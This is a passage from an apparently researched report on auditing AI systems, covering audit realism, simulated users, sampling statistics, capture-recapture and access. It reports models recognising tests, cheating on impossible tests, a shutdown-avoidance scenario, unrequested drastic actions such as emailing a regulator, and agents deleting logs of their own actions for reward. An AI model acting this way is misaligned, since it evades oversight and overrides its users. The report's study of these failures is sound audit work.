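Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem with invented scenarios than with replay because invented scenarios often look artificial. Counting how often a model's output mentions being tested misses any evaluation awareness that does not appear in the output.

Researchers also measure how realistic an audit is with the realism win rate. They show a model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ask which is real. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the audit transcript as the real one. If the model could not tell them apart, the rate would be 50%.

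In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used this measure on audits in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a program without altering its tests, one of which was impossible to pass. The win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when they gave the auditor real standing instructions, tool definitions and code to copy from. Sonnet cheated about as often in both setups.

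The same materials left the win rate near zero in a scenario where the model learns that it will be shut down and can prevent it, because the situation itself revealed that it was a test. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3%.

The measure is also biased against harmful conversations. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another, Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the harmful ones as fake. Even a perfect imitation of a harmful conversation would therefore score below 50% against ordinary chats.

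In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested Dish and a second technique, critique refinement, in which the auditor drafts four versions of its next move. A copy of the audited model explains what looks fake about each, the auditor revises each draft twice, and the copy chooses the most realistic. The table gives the realism win rates.

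| Audited model | Petri alone | With critique refinement | Petri alone, coding scenarios | With Dish, coding scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Every model improved, but each could still usually recognize the audit. Combining the techniques in coding scenarios worked best, but GPT-5.5 still reached only 9%. OpenAI's replays of Codex tasks reached 49.5% in a similar comparison, but had the advantage of starting from real work.

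Greater realism also raised scores for concerning behaviour for Sonnet, Opus and Gemini and lowered them for GPT-5.5. In the ordinary audits, Sonnet often received obviously harmful requests and refused them. In the realistic ones, the harm was part of routine work or built up gradually, and Sonnet went along with it more often. GPT-5.5's high scores had come largely from drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, in scenarios with documented wrongdoing and no human available. The realistic audits did not create those conditions.

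The artificial scenarios made some models look better and another look worse, which is a more serious problem than a uniform error. If they had made every model look 20% safer, the ranking of models would still be right.

Auditors also face a trade-off between realism and finding failures. Ahlqvist and colleagues let ordinary Petri run for 235 turns instead of 30, which cost about as much as critique refinement. The worst transcripts from these long audits contained more concerning behaviour but looked less real. Conversely, when Anthropic made the temptations in its scenarios subtler for Petri 2.0, some models seem to have missed them.

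A compromise is to start the simulation from a real session. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits in which the auditor continues a public transcript of an ordinary coding session. This resembles replay, but the auditor can steer what happens next.

### Petri and ordinary chats rank models alike

Models rank in nearly the same order on Petri's scenarios as on WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, even though Petri's scenarios are full of high-stakes temptations and WildChat consists mostly of short everyday requests.

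Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models by their answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They used GPT-5.4 to check each answer for anything misaligned, without giving it a list of failures to look for. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published chart of Petri results. The two rankings of these models had a rank correlation of 0.973, where 1 means an identical order, and agreed on 53 of the 55 possible pairs. If there were no ties, one model's position differed by two places and two others' by one.

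Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and do not choose between them. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. In that case, an outside auditor could learn a lot about serious risks from harmless prompts that are easy to run. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, and both methods may be measuring general quality.

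The second explanation seems more likely. A reviewer told to flag anything that seems misaligned is, by design, measuring something close to general quality. Newer models have also improved on most of the traits that Petri scores, so two rankings that both put newer models ahead will agree even if they measure different things. A better test would compare models released at about the same time, or compare one specific Petri score, such as deception of users, with the WildChat results.

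The reviewer is another possible source of error, because an OpenAI model was judging OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll got almost the same order when they repeated the ranking with a different reviewer, o3, but that was another OpenAI model. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri chart from their release dates.

For now, the result supports using WildChat to rank models overall, but it does not show that a model which behaves well in everyday conversations will refuse to sabotage its overseers.

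### Do simulated users behave like people?

Many chatbot audits need a simulated user that can keep a conversation going. If that user is easier to deal with than a real one, the chatbot will look better than it is.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, took about 1,000 real conversations in 16 subject areas, from health to song-writing. They summarised each user's goal and gave the same task to seven simulated users. Real users averaged 150 words per conversation. Six of the simulated users averaged between 309 and 2,102 words, and the seventh, a model trained on WildChat to write like a user, averaged 90.

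Simulated users also gave more praise, expressed joy more often and volunteered more about their circumstances. Most made fewer language errors. Liu and colleagues warn that these differences could make evaluations too optimistic. Students in the MonitrLLM pilot most often reported that ChatGPT answered a different question from the one they meant. Tests with simulated users could understate this failure, because a user who explains everything in full is less likely to be misunderstood.

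In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), 146 people held 2,124 conversations with chatbots about travel, recipes, gifts and learning a skill. The paper compared these with 1,856 simulated conversations and also found differences. In every task except choosing gifts, people were more likely to work step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start. The two groups also differed in how they gave feedback and how aware they were of invented facts.

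#### Pushing back

Simulated users need to react to the same things as real users, as well as write in a realistic style. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took WildChat replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed something the user had said. Simulated users saw the same conversations and wrote the next message. An AI reviewer then labelled whether each real or simulated message pushed back, meaning that it doubted or disputed the reply or insisted on the user's own position. The main comparison, between real users and users simulated by GPT-6 Luna, covers 1,777 conversations in which both replied.

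| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real users objected more than twice as often when the assistant disagreed with them, while Luna, as a simulated user, objected equally often whether or not it disagreed. Labelling accounts for part of that difference, because Luna often responded to a challenge with "I meant ...", and about half of those messages were insisting on the same point in different words. Sonnet and Opus reacted to disagreement but argued far more than people did. The Sonnet and Opus figures come from only about 200 conversations.

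Luna's objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that an AI reviewer judged to be false, real users pushed back 12.2% of the time and Luna 58.1%. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

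This could hide one of the most worrying chatbot failures, reinforcing a false belief over many messages. Suppose the assistant endorses the belief five times, and each endorsement has the same chance of drawing an objection. At the real users' rate, 52% of conversations would contain no objection, compared with only 1.3% at Luna's. The simulated user would usually interrupt the reinforcement that the auditor wanted to observe.

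Huang tried two remedies. Showing Luna real users' replies from similar conversations brought its overall level of pushback closer to theirs, but did not make it react to disagreement. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, restored the difference between its responses to challenges and to endorsements. But Luna still disputed most of the challenges that the reviewer judged wrong.

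AI models did all the labelling in this study, and the one used to judge correctness came from the same family as Luna. When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled 150 of the challenges, the pattern for Luna was similar, but real users appeared somewhat more sensitive to correctness. The evidence is enough to show that simulated users differ greatly, so an auditor cannot assume that a result from one will hold for another.

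#### Giving up

There is much less evidence on whether simulated users give up as people do. Huang reports that real users left more often after a challenge, while simulated users rarely left at all, but this comparison used only 300 conversations. In another sample, Luna chose not to reply 3.5% of the time. This rose to 13.1% when Huang added an instruction to use only what the user had shown they knew. How readily a simulated user gives up may therefore depend largely on how the auditor words the prompt. Huang also cites earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, who found simulated users too cooperative in tests of customer-service agents.

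Simulated users might stop writing at the same rate as real users but for different reasons. Real logs are not enough to check this, because they rarely show why a person stopped.

### Which conclusions survive poor imitation

The safest conclusion from a simulated audit is that a system can fail in a certain way. If an assistant writes a program that deletes a simulated user's data, the finding holds even if that user was unusually polite, as long as a real person could plausibly make the same request. Results from Petri's more elaborate scenarios need more care, because a real deployment may never combine documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to ignore it and nobody to contact.

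Differences between matched accounts are still fairly reliable when the simulated users behave unrealistically. If GPT-4o likes angry posts more often than a real conservative would, it does so on all 80 of a persona's accounts, so X still causes any difference between accounts with a declared age of 25 and those with a declared age of 55. Similarly, an auditor who asks an assistant identical benefits questions for two regions can compare the error rates even if the wording is a little stiff. But the result applies to users who behave as the agents did. Morosini and colleagues found that X's response to a profile varied between personas, so a real person who behaves differently might see a different effect, or none.

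Comparisons between two models or two versions are less reliable. They hold if the simulation distorts the behaviour of both equally, and the Petri experiments show that it may not. An auditor can at least repeat the comparison with a second simulated user or a more realistic set-up, and distrust the result if the two models or versions swap places.

The absolute figures from these tests are not estimates of what happens to ordinary users. The 39% increase in toxic posts on X depends on how the simulated agents clicked, and the share of Petri scenarios in which a model deceives depends on who wrote the scenarios.

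A simulated test that finds no failures is also weak evidence that the system works well. A simulated user who explains everything, corrects the assistant's mistakes and never leaves will not trigger failures that begin with a vague request or an uncorrected error. For the same reason, auditors can learn little from simulated conversations about how long real people persist with a bad assistant or what they do afterwards.

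Auditors who have some real conversations can use them to check a simulated user before relying on it. They can stop each conversation at a point that matters for the audit, have the simulated user write the next message, and compare it with what the person wrote. The comparison should cover pushback in an audit of sycophancy, and the decision to leave in an audit of customer service. A general rating of how human the messages sound would not have revealed the problem with Luna.

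## Which failures each method can and cannot find

An audit misses a failure either because the reviewed outputs contain no case of it or because the judge mistakes a bad output for a good one. For a random sample, the chance of the first kind of miss is easy to calculate.

### The chance of seeing a failure at least once

Suppose a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations and an auditor draws *n* conversations at random. Each one has a chance of 1 − *p* of being free of the failure, so the chance that all of them are free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore:

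**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If a failure affects 1 in 1,000 conversations, a sample of 1,000 has only a 63% chance of including at least one case, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate when an auditor finds no failures. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the rate were higher than 3/*n*, at least 95% of samples of that size would contain a failure. An auditor who finds no failures in 10,000 conversations can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.03%. For an assistant with 1,000,000 conversations a month, a rate of 0.03% would still mean 300 failures a month.

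Medicine has used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. The rule gives an upper limit on how often an event happens, not an estimate of how often it does. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance favours the rule for side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale, but the results can make some of them look more common than they are.

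The rule also assumes that the judge recognises every case. If the judge catches only 80% of them, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*. Searching for an unknown kind of failure is harder, because one odd answer among thousands may not stand out. Williams and colleagues allowed for this when they set a limit of about 3 per 100,000 for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. With about 700,000 responses, the simple rule would have given 0.43 per 100,000. Their limit was higher because they required 10 appearances instead of one and allowed for as many as 10 new kinds at once.

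### Two hypothetical faults

The following figures are hypothetical. They add two faults to the assistant in the running example, which handles 1,000,000 conversations a month:

- The common fault occurs in 1 of 1,000 conversations. Users notice it half the time and report one in 100 of the cases they notice.
- The rare fault occurs in 1 of 200,000 conversations. It is more serious, so users notice 80% of cases and report 5% of those.

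| In one month | Common fault | Rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cases | 1,000 | 5 |
| Expected user reports | 5 | 0.2 (18% chance of any) |
| Expected cases in a random sample of 10,000 logs | 10 | 0.05 (5% chance of any) |
| Cases found by scanning every log at 80% sensitivity | 800 | 4 |
| False flags from that scan at a 0.1% false-positive rate | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |

Five reports are enough to alert the operator to the common fault, but not to estimate its rate. Ten cases in a random sample put the rate between roughly 0.05% and 0.18%.

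Neither reports nor a sample would be likely to reveal the rare fault in a given month. Over a year, the chance of at least one report rises to 91%, while 12 monthly samples would have a 45% chance of including a case. A random sample would need about 600,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including one.

Scanning every log finds about four of the five cases, but only one flag in 250 is correct. Checking all the flags at two minutes each would take about 33 hours, which a company could manage. However, these figures assume a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is much stricter than the 5% METR allowed when it tested AI reviewers.

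A simulated audit can find a rare fault much faster if the auditor thinks to test the right situation. Suppose an assistant sometimes overwrites files that share a name, but only when users ask it to merge two folders. Users ask for this in 1 in 10,000 conversations, and the fault occurs in 1 in 20 of those cases. An auditor who invents 60 such requests has a 95% chance of seeing the fault, but thousands of requests about other subjects would not reveal it.

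### Differences that no single user can see

Suppose the assistant refuses 12% of requests from one group of users and 10% from another. Each user sees only their own answers and refusals, so nobody sees the difference. An auditor comparing the two groups needs this many cases from each:

**cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing 12% from 10% takes about 3,800 cases per group, and distinguishing 11% from 10% takes nearly four times as many.

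A log review could compare the same number of real conversations if the logs record which group each user belongs to. But it cannot ensure that both groups make the same requests, as a simulated audit can.

Matching the requests can also reduce the number of requests the test needs. Suppose the assistant refuses only the first group's version in 3% of pairs and only the second group's version in 1%. The difference in refusal rates is still two percentage points, but about 780 pairs would be enough to detect it.

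Practical problems can shrink such a test. Morosini and colleagues planned to run 1,120 accounts on X, but verification failures during sign-up left them with 826. Their 56 groups averaged about 15 accounts instead of 20, which weakens the already exploratory comparisons within each persona.

### Failures that users do not mention

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, estimated how often a search for complaints would miss a failure. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It labelled 63% of them as containing a failure. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failed conversations. The failure was visible in 12%, and the other 9% were mixed. In the most common patterns, the user left abruptly, got a plausible answer to a different question, or accepted a confident wrong answer.

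A user may notice a failure that is invisible in this sense and simply close the window. In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one message, so they had no later turn in which to object. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible, which is still a large share for an operator to miss but much less than 79%.

The labels are also uncertain. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 86% of conversations when they read the transcripts directly, and on 94% when they worked from lists of signals, such as "user expresses frustration", that AI models had already extracted. Two models can agree and both be wrong, especially when they start from the same list.

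Potts and Sudhof then replayed 2,000 of the one-message conversations through four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most failures were still invisible. The fall is good evidence that models have improved on these requests. The finding about visibility is much weaker evidence, because a replayed conversation with one user message contains no user reaction. We still don't know whether people now notice a larger share of failures.

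### The methods compared by type of failure

The ratings in this table assume that the auditors are competent and have the access each method normally requires.

| Type of failure | End-user audit | Post-hoc audit | Simulated audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible errors** | Good: users know what they wanted | Good: a random sample also gives a rate | Good for known kinds, but simulated users may explain too much to trigger them |
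| **Unnoticed errors** | Poor | Good if reviewers can check the right answer | Good if auditors fix the right answer in advance |
| **Harm to third parties** | Poor unless the people affected take part | Fair: reviewers may see the cause but rarely the harm | Fair: auditors can invent the third party but cannot observe real harm |
| **Group differences** | Poor for one user, better with pooled reports | Fair if logs identify the groups | Good: auditors can change one detail at a time |
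| **Slow effects on users** | Fair: users or relatives may notice eventually | Poor if reviewers see each conversation separately | Poor: simulated users do not change as people do |
| **Rare severe events** | Fair if people recognise and report them | Poor with a random sample, better with a full scan | Good for situations somebody has thought of |
| **Actions by agents** | Fair: users see the results but few of the steps | Good if the logs are complete | Fair: depends on how realistic the tools are |

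Reviewers can easily overlook harm to third parties in a log because the user may be satisfied. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude described people in the user's life as "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told the user what to do about the relationship. The person described had no chance to reply and would probably never learn what Claude had written. A reviewer can catch this kind of harm only if the review standard covers people outside the conversation.

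All three methods are worst at detecting slow effects. Sharma and colleagues could see a user asking Claude to script romantic messages across 50 to 100 exchanges, but not whether that person had stopped writing their own a year later. To find out, an auditor would have to follow the same people for months, with their consent, and compare them with similar people who used the system less.

A log review of agents also cannot find actions missing from the logs. Logging software loses records when it crashes or restarts. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, also cites research in which agents deleted records of their own actions, sometimes without being asked to, when doing so raised their reward. Techniques that prove nobody has altered a log do not help, because they cannot show that the log was ever complete.

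### Finding a failure, measuring it and explaining it

A single convincing case shows that a failure exists, so even a badly biased source can help find new failures, as public complaints about GPT-4o's flattery did. Measuring how often a failure occurs requires a representative sample and a judge with known error rates. Similarly, drug regulators rely on voluntary reports to discover side effects, but the guidance described in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* advises against using the number of reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

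A method can be good at finding a failure but bad at estimating how common it is. Replay, for example, would have revealed calculator hacking before release but badly underestimated how common it would be in GPT-5.4.

To establish a cause, an auditor has to change one thing and hold the rest fixed. The logs alone could not show why potentially disempowering Claude conversations increased during 2025, but an auditor could investigate by replaying the same conversation openings to an older and a newer model. If the newer model gave more harmful answers, the change of model would be at least part of the cause. If both models' answers were equally harmful, a change in what people were asking would be a more likely cause.

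Sharma and colleagues tested one possible influence, the training of models on people's preferences. They used invented prompts and a preference model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would favour and that developers use to reward models during training. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. This result and the above-average user ratings for such conversations make training on short-term preferences a plausible cause, but they do not show how much of the problem it explains.

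### Estimating what two methods both missed

When two methods examine the same conversations, the overlap between their findings can help estimate how many failures neither found. Ecologists developed this technique, called capture-recapture, to count animals. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* used it to estimate how many deaths were missing from both official and church records. The formula is:

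**missed by both = b × c / a**

Here *a* is the number of cases in both lists, and *b* and *c* are the numbers that appear in only one.

Suppose users report 60 conversations with a certain failure, and reviewers who scan the same month's logs confirm 80. Twenty-four conversations are on both lists, so 36 are only in the user reports and 56 only in the review. Multiplying 36 by 56 and dividing by 24 gives an estimate of 84 failures that both methods missed. Adding the 116 that at least one method found gives an estimated total of 200.

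Users reported 24 of the 80 cases that reviewers found, or 30%. If users are equally likely to report the cases that reviewers missed, their 60 reports are 30% of all cases, so the total is 200. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. *Hepatitis A surveillance* gives a version of the formula that corrects for small samples. That version puts the total at 197, with a 95% range of 148 to 245.

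#### When both methods miss the same things

The estimate is reliable only if the two methods miss cases independently. Suppose there were 500 failures, but in 300 of them the user believed a false answer. Those users reported nothing, and the reviewers missed the same 300 because they were searching for signs of frustration. The lists would still contain 60 and 80 conversations, with 24 in common, so the formula would still give 200, with a 95% range far below 500.

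This kind of shared blind spot is likely in AI audits, because failures that annoy users are easier for everyone to find. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources to help detect dependence between any two. But a third source does not help with cases that all three miss, and *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites a warning that nobody can directly test whether the sources are independent. The best protection is to choose methods with different weaknesses. For example, user complaints would pair better with a reviewer who checks answers against official rules than with a search for upset users.

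Theodoro measured how much the choice matters by replaying recorded agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down the software that forwarded two activity logs. Each run had roughly 316 to 353 actions. A separate ledger, which was not given to the estimator, recorded the true number. A third source recorded the final state of the files and accounts the agents had worked on. It missed actions that the agents later undid, but it did not depend on the forwarding software.

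With the third source, the estimate's 95% range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Without it, the range did so in only 10 of the same runs, because one outage affected both logs. Those estimates were too low by an average of 54 actions, but the typical range was fewer than four actions wide, so a reader would have thought them very precise.

The good result also calls for caution, because Theodoro excluded 23 of his 300 planned runs for technical faults, such as a laptop going to sleep. If all 23 counted as failures, the success rate would be 90%, too low to meet his standard with confidence. He also tested only one arrangement of software. In simulations where the logs lost 20% more of the actions that the third source could not record, the range contained the true number only about 19% of the time and was barely wider than before.

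#### When the lists count different things

Too little overlap can instead make the formula overestimate the number of missed failures. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compared failures of GitHub and Amazon's cloud service that users reported with those the companies announced. Users had reported four of GitHub's five major failures and two of Amazon's four, but the full lists hardly overlapped. The paper attributes this to users and operators having different ideas of which failures are worth reporting. For those lists, the formula would estimate a huge number of missed failures, most of which would not exist.

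Auditors therefore need one definition of the failure and a reliable way to match cases. They can match user reports with log reviews by conversation. A simulated audit produces new conversations, so auditors can match its findings with those of other methods only by type of failure. Some types are much easier for every method to find, so the formula will usually underestimate how many types remain.

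#### An estimate from one list

Auditors with only one list of failures can count the types that appear in it just once. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies an older statistical result to software testing. If *n* reports include *s* defects that appear exactly once, then *s*/*n* estimates the chance that the next report describes a defect nobody has reported yet. Many defects that appear only once therefore suggest that many others have not been reported.

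In the MonitrLLM pilot, the 45 failed conversations fell into six types, two of which appeared only once. Dividing two by 45 gives an estimate that about 4% of further failures from similar students would belong to a new type. The estimate is low partly because the types are broad. Splitting "factual error" into a separate type for each subject would have produced more types that appeared only once, and so a higher estimate.

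Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call *s*/*n* an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true figure in just 53% of samples. It is also biased in the same ways as the reports. For example, a defect that users never notice will not appear in the list, however many reports arrive.

### How one method's finding becomes another's test

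These weaknesses are a good reason to use the methods in sequence. For the hypothetical fault that overwrites files, an operator could proceed as follows:

1. A user reports losing files after asking the assistant to merge two folders.
2. Reviewers search the month's logs for similar requests. They find 100, of which five went wrong, so the fault affects about 5% of these requests.
3. Auditors replay the requests while changing one detail at a time, such as whether any files share a name. This identifies the cause.
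4. Engineers change the assistant, and auditors keep the requests as a permanent test for later versions.

The fourth step needs more runs than an operator might expect. Sixty runs without a failure would put the failure rate below about 5% of these requests, which is no lower than the rate before the fix. Six hundred would put it below 0.5%. Only 1 in 10,000 conversations contains such a request, so this would mean fewer than one failure in 2,000,000 conversations. A random sample would need 6,000,000 conversations without a failure to support the same claim. The targeted test needs far fewer runs, but it covers only this way of triggering the fault.

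*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant built from AI agents. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other automated checks, yet over eight weeks it had 22 incidents that went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. In one, a logging fault fed an error page to the language model, which wrote a confident report about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened. A person reading the system's output caught roughly 70% of the failures.

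That figure makes automated checks look worse than they are, because Wu included only incidents that the checks had initially missed. The person was also the system's owner, who knew it far better than an ordinary user would. In a review of 15 of the incidents, the automated checks had prevented none in advance, but new checks based on the owner's lessons would have blocked 87% from happening again. Automated tests can therefore help stop known failures from returning, but somebody has to find those failures first.

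A new test also needs to be tested, because it can pass without checking anything. Wu discovered 67 checks that had been running empty commands for months and passing every time. The remedy was to break the system deliberately and confirm that each check raised an alarm. For the overwritten files, the operator could run the new test on the old version of the assistant. The test should fail about 5% of the time.

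Log review can also expose faults in simulated tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reviewed the logs of agents taking standard tests and found a major bug in the software connecting an agent to one test, TAU-Bench. The scores alone had not revealed the bug. The researchers discovered it only after the evaluation had finished, and they removed the affected results.

None of these studies matched individual failures across user reports, log reviews and simulated tests of the same AI system. An operator could do this by running all three methods for the same month with a shared list of failure types, keeping each team from seeing the others' findings until the end. That would show how many failure types only one method finds. Auditors now have to infer this from studies of different systems.

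## Who can run each audit, what it costs and what the law requires

To compare all three methods on one system, an organisation would need the system's user reports, its logs and a working copy of the model. Usually only the developer has all of these. Other auditors have to choose a method that their access allows.

### Levels of access

Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also covers the model's internals and how the developer trained it. Grey-box access falls in between, for example when a company shows a trusted auditor its documentation and allows controlled tests. Because a log review cannot start without logs, the table below treats them separately, which this scale does not.

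| What the auditor can see | Who usually has this access | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the auditor's own inputs | Anyone with an account | End-user audits, invented test cases, replay of public conversations |
| Records that users hand over | Researchers who recruit volunteers | A small log review |
| Logs of production traffic | The developer, or the business that runs the product | Failure rates in real use, replay of recent conversations |
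| The model's private reasoning | The developer and any outsiders it admits | Better detection of faults that leave little trace in the answer |
| Internals and training data | The developer | Better explanations of why a failure happens |

None of the three methods requires the last kind of access, but it can help a great deal. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

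Access to a model does not guarantee access to logs of its use. Anyone can download and inspect an open-weight model, but people run their own copies, so there may be no central log. A developer can also lack logs when businesses build its model into their own products. It may learn how people use the model only if those businesses monitor use and report back, but privacy law or a contract may forbid them to share the records. If a hospital uses a note-taking tool built on another company's model, the hospital or the tool's vendor may be the only one that can review the logs.

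### Internal and external auditors

Developers have the best evidence about their own systems, but also the most reason to keep it private. The main argument for internal audits is that a developer's staff can read recent traffic, repeat the review every week and change the model when they find a fault. Most of the log reviews and replays with known results come from OpenAI and Anthropic because few others could have run them.

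An internal audit team works for the company it audits, and that company decides which failures to look for, which traffic to exclude and what to publish. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that some benefit from withholding "socially useful, but personally disfavorable information". One participant asked how anybody could trust internal compliance monitoring when so many compliance failures occur. Even an honest team may miss a fault because it shares the assumptions that caused it.

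Outsiders can ask questions that a company would rather avoid, but their evidence is limited because they either work with black-box access or depend on the developer's terms, as METR did when it investigated OpenAI's agents. Workshop participants also complained that third-party evaluations are often one-off events, which is a problem when failure rates change during a model's deployment.

The two kinds of audit work better together, provided the outsider controls the part that the company could most easily distort. Suppose a company labels a million conversations with an AI reviewer and publishes a failure rate. An outside auditor could check the labels without repeating the whole review, by reading 300 conversations drawn at random from those labelled sound. If none contains a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the conversations labelled sound contain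 one. This is a weak limit for rare failures, but the check would expose a reviewer that missed common ones. The auditor has to draw the sample from the complete records, because a company that chose the 300 could leave out the worst.

### What the audits cost, and who pays

User-led audits look cheap partly because users often work unpaid. Detecting the regional gap in wrong answers about benefits takes about 870 questions. If checking each answer takes five minutes, that is about 73 hours of work, whether volunteers ask the questions or paid staff find them in the logs. At $20 an hour, the work would cost about $1,450, but a company's accounts include that cost only if the company pays for the work.

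One participant quoted by Rao and colleagues said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Frequent requests for feedback during ordinary use can therefore annoy most users and still produce a skewed sample.

Some auditors also have to read harmful material. People who test a toxicity classifier may read insults aimed at groups they belong to, because they were recruited for their experience of such insults. Staff who review targeted samples of logs see a concentrated selection of the worst conversations. AI reviewers can do much of this reading, but people still have to label the transcripts used to check the AI reviewers.

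#### Privacy

A log review uses conversations that people started for other reasons. The user may have agreed to the review in a settings menu, but the people they mention have not. For example, someone who asks a chatbot how to help a depressed sister discloses the sister's illness. Replay has the same problem because it reuses real messages, and so does a user report with a transcript attached. Tests with invented users largely avoid this problem.

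Removing names is often not enough to protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research on the risk that timestamps and details of what an AI agent did could help someone identify its user. They also cite a study of WildChat in which software for detecting personal details mostly missed the sensitive content in sexually explicit stories.

#### Computing and staff

Using an AI reviewer to read ordinary chats is cheap. If a model costs $1 per million tokens it reads and the average conversation has 2,000 tokens, reading the running example's 1,000,000 monthly conversations once would cost about $2,000. Replay costs more because a model has to write each response before a reviewer can judge it.

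Audits of agents can be far more expensive. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents used around $300 of computing per transcript. Participants in the NIST workshops also named long agent tasks and the difficulty of hiring qualified people as particular sources of cost. One described waiting months for permission to begin field studies that were exempt from the usual rules on human subjects.

#### Deceiving platforms

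Unlike log reviews and user reports, sock-puppet audits deceive people. The AI agents that audited X liked posts and followed accounts, so real users received likes and follows from people who did not exist. Fake job applications can also waste a recruiter's time. Researchers defend such tests by arguing that a company suspected of discrimination has little reason to supply the evidence. Civil rights investigators made the same argument for sending matched applicants to employers.

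Platforms usually forbid fake accounts in their terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case about researchers who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination, a federal court held that merely breaking such terms is not a crime under the main US computer-hacking law. A platform can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. Auditors can limit the harm from fake accounts by using only as many as they need for statistically reliable results, and by avoiding contact with real users when they can answer the audit question without it. Sending invented messages to a chatbot deceives no one unless a person is writing the replies.

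### Data donation

Outsiders can get real records without a company's cooperation if users choose to share their own. This is called data donation, and it typically has four steps:

1. The user downloads their history. In the EU, data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them.
2. Software on the user's device extracts the records the study needs and removes obvious identifiers.
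3. The user checks what is left, deletes anything they want to keep private and agrees to share the rest.
4. The researchers combine the donations and review them as they would any other log.

Researchers can also ask donors what they were trying to do, as the MonitrLLM pilot did.

The weakness of donated records is selection bias. People with embarrassing or distressing conversations are less likely to donate, and those who do may delete the conversations an auditor most needs. Suppose 10% of users discuss sensitive subjects, and the assistant fails in 20% of their conversations and 2% of everyone else's. If all users have the same number of conversations, the true failure rate is 3.8%. If only 2% of the users who discuss sensitive subjects donate, compared with 10% of the others, the failure rate in the donated records is about 2.4%.

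An auditor who knew that 10% of users belonged to the sensitive group could give that group's records more weight and recover the 3.8%, as long as donors in each group resembled the people who refused. Weighting cannot restore conversations that donors deleted. Outsiders seldom know what share of users belongs to each group, but a developer could publish those shares without releasing any conversations.

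### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its main monitoring duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness.

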